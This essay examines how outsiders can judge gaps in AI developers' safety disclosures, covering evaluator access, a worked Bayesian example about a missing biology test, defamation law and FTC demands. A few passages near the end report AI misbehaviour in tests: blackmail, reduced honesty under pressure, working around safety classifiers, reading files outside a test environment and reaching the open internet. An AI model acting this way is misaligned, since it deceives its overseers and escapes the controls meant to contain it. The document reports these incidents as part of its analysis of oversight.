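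They also looked for effects on policy. Of 211 adverse findings, including less serious ones, 40 had some documented influence, but only one led to binding action, so a company that ignores an evaluator will seldom face legal consequences. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish a list of the recommendations they accept, with a timetable, and their reasons for rejecting the rest. This would also help outsiders tell whether a developer has fixed a problem without announcing it or has not fixed it at all.

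### Secrets, security and the next invitation

Developers have reasons to be wary of embedded evaluators. People who work in a company's offices may come across trade secrets unrelated to their assessment, and METR now has agreements with two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Sharing documents also creates a legal risk, because a court may later order the evaluator to hand them over.

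Evaluators can be targets for hackers too. METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. These incidents are a reason to worry about sending secrets to evaluators, but they also strengthen the case for having evaluators work on site, where the data can stay on the developer's machines.

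The public has more reason to worry about how much evaluators depend on developers to keep giving them access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. It lists 15 reports on particular models, and developers cooperated on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone could download. For closed models, an evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill can test only the public version. Access can also end for reasons outside the evaluator's control, as Britain's AI Security Institute found with Mythos 5.1.

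If an evaluator left out three of every four adverse findings to protect its access, a clean report would be no more reassuring than if the developer had deleted them. The chance of a serious problem would again be 26%, and readers would see no redaction notice.

METR's record is some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR's updated review, which took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of the report and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in that review, as it did in November when it called the risk from the July models low. Neither case shows how the arrangement would hold up if METR concluded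 that a model was too dangerous to use.

Developers can also make themselves look better by choosing when to invite evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may prefer to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results, and that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere while evaluators are present. They recommend continuous assessment, which removes the choice of timing but gives evaluators longer to grow close to the people they assess. To counter this, the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could review the findings, if the developer lets them see enough of the evidence.

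## What journalists, regulators and researchers may say and do

Few gaps in a developer's reporting are independently investigated, so journalists, regulators and researchers usually have to decide how to respond using public evidence. The same evidence can justify one response and not another, because some mistakes do more harm than others. A reporter who asks an unnecessary question wastes a few minutes of a press officer's time, but one who wrongly prints that a company hid a dangerous result misleads readers, harms the company and may lose a lawsuit. A regulator may have to act on a danger that is less likely than not if ignoring it could lead to many deaths.

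### A missing biology result

Suppose firm C reported in the system card for its last model that the model stayed below the firm's danger threshold for biological weapons. Its next model is stronger, and the new card doesn't mention biological weapons. A reporter emails the company to ask whether it ran the tests and gets no reply. An outsider can work through the case in six steps:

1. State the suspicion as an exact claim.
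2. List the other explanations.
3. Estimate how likely the silence would be under each explanation, using a range.
4. Calculate how likely the claim is at each end of the range.
5. Write down what evidence would change the answer.
6. Decide what to say or do, given the cost of a mistake.

The exact suspicion here is that firm C finished its biological tests on the new model and that the model crossed the threshold.

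Firm C may instead have got a good result and left it out of the card. Or it may have no finished tests, because it skipped them, ran late or relied on results for another model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) openly relies on another model's results. Google DeepMind had tested a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached none of the company's danger thresholds. It judged that Flash had no meaningful new dangerous abilities by comparison, and reported additional testing of Flash only for hacking. Firm C couldn't easily make the same argument, because its new model is stronger than the one it tested.

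How surprising firm C's silence is depends on what it and similar companies normally publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, so the same omission by an unfamiliar developer would mean little. It means more from firm C, which reported these results last time. A written promise to publish would make the silence more surprising still, though companies' promises vary widely. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their commitments to share evaluation results, giving Anthropic 77%, OpenAI 64%, Google DeepMind 43% and the lowest scorer 0%. Companies don't always withhold bad results, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some that cross their thresholds.

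These facts don't give exact probabilities, so the outsider tries one charitable set of numbers and one suspicious set. "Silence" here means both the omission and the unanswered email.

| Explanation | Chance before the silence | Chance of silence (charitable) | Chance of silence (suspicious) | Chance after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, crossed the threshold | 25% | 30% | 60% | 25% to 60% |
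| Tested, stayed below it | 50% | 15% | 5% | 25% to 10% |
| No finished test | 25% | 60% | 30% | 50% to 30% |

Under the charitable assumptions, a developer is 30% likely to stay silent whether or not the model crossed the threshold in a test. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that the model crossed it stays at 25%. Under the suspicious assumptions, the developer is 60% likely to stay silent if the model crossed the threshold and about 13% likely otherwise. The ratio is then 4.5, and silence raises the probability from 25% to 60%.

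The outsider therefore can't say whether the suspicion is more likely true than false. The weaker claim that firm C has no reassuring result for its new model is 75% to 90% likely to be true.

If an employee confirmed that firm C had finished the tests, the chance that the model crossed the threshold would be between 50% and 86%. If firm C had published the results in a separate risk report, nothing would be missing. If firm C gave a reason for the omission, an outsider could check whether the reason fits what the firm left out and when.

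### How sure is sure enough?

For the last step, the outsider can compare the harm from the two possible mistakes:

chance needed = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly holding back)

Suppose demanding documents unnecessarily does one-ninth as much harm as failing to demand them when the model crossed the threshold. A regulator then needs only a 10% chance that the model crossed it to justify demanding them. The other figures in this table also rest on invented estimates of harm.

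| Response | What has to be true | Chance needed | Chance in firm C's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The model crossed the threshold in a test | 1% | 25% to 60% |
| Demand documents | The model crossed the threshold in a test | 10% | 25% to 60% |
| Restrict the model until firm C shows its results | The model would cross the threshold, tested or not | 50% | 42% to 70% |
| Print that firm C hid a dangerous result | The model crossed the threshold in a test, and firm C hid it | 95% | At most 60% |

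The probability relevant to a restriction is higher because it includes untested models, which are assumed in the table to cross the threshold as often as tested ones (one time in three). A regulator who feared a biological attack more than a delayed product would restrict the model at a much lower probability than 50%. A newspaper couldn't lower its standard in the same way, because the danger of biological weapons doesn't make an accusation about firm C's conduct more likely to be true.

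### Words a reporter can defend

Small differences in wording change what a reporter has to know.

| Wording | What the reporter needs to know |
|---|---|
| "did not report test results" | The results are missing from the card and from the developer's other documents |
| "did not say whether it tested" | The developer hasn't answered the question anywhere else |
| "did not respond to questions" | The right people received the questions and had time to answer |
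| "declined to say" | The developer replied but wouldn't answer |
| "failed to publish" | The developer had a duty to publish, or had promised to |
| "withheld the results" | The results exist |
| "hid the results" | The results exist, and the developer meant to keep people from learning them |

Journalists have sometimes claimed slightly more than the evidence supported. Transformer, an AI policy publication, wrote in *We need to know what's happening with AI* that for weeks after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro it was "unclear if Google had conducted any safety testing". But about a week after the launch, Google had told Fortune that it had tested the model. Outsiders couldn't verify this, so it would have been accurate to write that Google had not published the results but said it had tested the model.

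When Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Semafor's headline said that Anthropic "skirts" a safety review, and the text underneath said the company "declined to submit" the model. "Skirts" suggests that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny, but the White House's request to companies, reported two weeks later, offered a different explanation. Semafor could have written that Anthropic had not given the institute the model before release, which would have been accurate both before and after that news.

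Firm C's silence supports only the first three wordings in the table. A reporter could write, "Firm C reported biological weapons tests for its last model but not for its new, more capable one, and did not respond when asked whether it had run them." The reporter could add that no public test result shows that the new model is below the firm's danger threshold.

### A fair chance to reply

A general request for comment is easy to ignore and hard to answer. The reporter should tell firm C exactly what the story will say, and ask questions that it can answer without revealing anything dangerous:

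- Did you finish biological weapons tests on this model before release?
- Did the model cross your threshold?
- Have you published the results anywhere else, or will you, and when?
- If you can't answer, what prevents you?

These questions match the rival explanations, so almost any answer would rule some out. The reporter should give the press office enough time to reach the people who ran the tests, and print the substance of its reply.

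The exchange also affects the legal risk. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A large AI developer would often count as a public figure in an argument about its models' safety. The Supreme Court has described recklessness as publishing despite serious doubts about the truth. A reporter who wrote in their notes that the suspicion about firm C was 25% to 60% likely to be true clearly has serious doubts, and would have trouble defending a story that stated it as fact.

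English law is harder on publishers, who normally have to prove that a damaging statement is true or rely on another defence. One such defence protects publishers who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, and judges may consider whether the publisher asked for the other side of the story. A company can sue only over a statement that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss.

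In both countries, attributing an accusation to "critics" usually gives the publisher little protection. Publishers are better protected if they set out the facts and label the conclusion as an opinion, because readers can then judge the inference themselves. This doesn't protect them if the opinion implies that the writer knows of undisclosed proof.

### What a regulator can demand

A regulator with the right powers can demand information that a developer has withheld. On October 14, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy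 policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

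An agency's demand for information is very weak evidence that anyone broke the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate because it suspects the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." The agency has to stay within its authority and ask for reasonably relevant information, and a company can challenge the demand. A reporter can write that the FTC is investigating whether companies misled consumers, but not that it has found they did.

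When test results are missing, the request for marketing materials matters most. No federal law makes developers publish their evaluations, but the FTC has long treated an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it when it made the claim. If firm C advertised its new model as safe from biological misuse, the FTC could ask for the tests behind the claim. If firm C had none, the advertisement could be unlawful even if the model later proved safe. If firm C had made no safety claims, the FTC would have much weaker grounds to act.

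The FTC generally keeps the documents it obtains in this way confidential, so outsiders may see nothing until it sues or settles.

The regulator can easily justify demanding documents from firm C, since even the charitable estimate is well above 10%. The case for a restriction is less clear, because the range of 42% to 70% includes the 50% needed to justify one. It would be sensible for the regulator to demand the documents first, with a short deadline, and decide on the restriction after reading them.

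### When a presumption is fair

If firm C ignores the demand, the regulator may want to treat the model as dangerous until the company proves otherwise. This is fair under conditions that an unanswered press email doesn't meet:

- The regulator had legal authority to ask, and asked for specific evidence.
- Firm C had the evidence, or had a duty to produce it.
- Firm C could show secret material in private.
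- The regulator warned firm C what would follow from a refusal.
- Firm C can end the presumption by producing good evidence.
- Other developers in the same position face the same rule.

The duty to produce evidence matters because, if the presumption covered only existing results, a company could avoid it by not testing. The last condition, that officials treat companies equally, is at issue in the FTC's investigation. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the agency's focus on Anthropic's executives appeared to confirm this. The FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI, so the evidence of unequal treatment is mixed. But if officials applied a presumption only to companies they disliked, developers would have as much reason to fear cooperating as refusing.

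The consequence of withholding information should also depend on what is missing. If firm C refuses to provide it, the regulator could defensibly say, "Firm C has not shown that its model is below the threshold. Until it does, it must use the safeguards required for a model above the threshold." The refusal would not justify saying that firm C's tests had found the model dangerous.

### Show how the answer moves

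Researchers can publish a range of answers instead of one. For firm C, they could show how the chance that the model crossed the threshold in a test depends on the starting estimate and the likelihood ratio.

| Chance before the silence | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 75% |

They could also report the tipping point, the value of an assumption at which the conclusion changes. A suspicion that starts at 25% becomes more likely than not when the ratio passes 3, while one that starts at 10% needs a ratio above 9. Two researchers who disagree about firm C can then see whether they disagree about the model or about the company's habits.

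The same approach works for a whole industry. Suppose 20 developers each release one model. Eight report results below a common danger threshold, two report results above it, and ten report nothing. The share of models below the threshold could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. That range is wide, but the claim that most of the models are below the threshold would be false only if at least eight of the ten unreported models were at or above it. That would be a rate of at least 80%, compared with 20% among the reported models. A researcher can give readers both rates and let them judge how plausible such a difference is.

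Researchers should also avoid recording "not reported" as "no". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on 30 indicators using only information the companies had released. The researchers acknowledged that companies may keep some security practices secret for good reasons and may lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with governments or other companies. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a company broke its promises, but readers are likely to miss this if a table shows only the score.

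### Does suspicion punish candour?

The main objection to treating developers with suspicion is that those who publish the most give critics the most material. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that a model had resorted to blackmail in a test. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the behaviour came from fictional scenarios designed to expose safety problems, and complained of "fear-mongering headlines", though it also argued that hiding such problems would breed mistrust. A company that had not run such a test would have avoided those headlines. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* adds that companies have a commercial reason to stay silent about risks, since good capability scores help to sell a product while reporting risks can increase legal liability.

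Searching for problems can also expose a developer to official attention, because it may find something to disclose. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about that many to find four tests in which its models had reached the open internet. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Evaluators who publish what they find can attract official attention too. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation includes METR. This doesn't prove that disclosure caused the investigation, but the possibility might be enough for a cautious company lawyer to advise against disclosure.

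The system cards of 2026 show why a simple count of bad findings would be misleading. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has 212 pages, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3.5 Flash has seven. In its summary alone, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent models, that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Google DeepMind refers readers to an earlier model's card for Flash's known limitations. A critic searching both documents for damaging quotations would find far more about Anthropic's model, but that wouldn't show that the model was more dangerous.

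Length is a poor measure of candour. Of the 212 pages in Anthropic's card, about 40 cover general capabilities, 27 cover the model's welfare, and only 16 cover chemical and biological tests. Google DeepMind wrote a seven-page card for a model that it considered no more dangerous than an earlier one, but it wrote a much fuller report for a major release in October. That report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), gave about ten pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with separate sections on elicitation and outside testing. Comparing the seven-page card with Anthropic's 212-page card therefore exaggerates the difference between the companies.

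An equally serious objection to being charitable is that more companies will choose silence if it has no consequences. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Meta's score on the transparency index fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI went from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. These scores don't show why the companies disclosed less, and the drop may partly reflect changes in what the index measured. But AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first, so the decline wasn't inevitable. The companies that fell behind don't seem to have faced consequences serious enough to make them change course.

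The two objections concern different losses of reputation, one from publishing an awkward result and the other from leaving it out. Suppose a developer would lose 10 points of reputation by publishing and 2 by staying silent, so silence saves it 8 points. Gentler treatment of disclosure might reduce the first loss to 6, but the developer would still lose less by staying silent. Harsher treatment of silence might raise the second loss to 6, which would still be less than 10. If critics did both, each loss would be 6, and the developer would no longer gain by leaving the result out.

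Journalists can make disclosure less damaging to developers by saying who found a problem and whether rivals have published the same test. For example, a story about Mythos 5.1's dishonesty could mention that Anthropic reported it, and that Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash contains no comparable result. Regulators can offer lower penalties to companies that report problems promptly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants suggested safe harbours, which give legal protection to those who disclose, and different levels of detail for different audiences. Such protection should cover the reporting, not the harm, or a company could escape responsibility for an accident by announcing it first.

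Raters and buyers can discourage developers from withholding results by giving no credit for missing ones. Outside testing also helps, because a developer gains less from withholding results if others can run the tests themselves. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions.

Suppose firm C finally answers the reporter. It says it finished the tests, the model crossed the threshold, and it added stronger safeguards before release. The reporter can now print the result, and should mention the safeguards and that firm C disclosed the result only when asked. The regulator can check the safeguards and treat firm C more leniently than a company whose result leaked, but less leniently than one that put the result in its card. Researchers can record one more case in which a silent developer had a bad result, which will help them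 slightly in estimating the next likelihood ratio.
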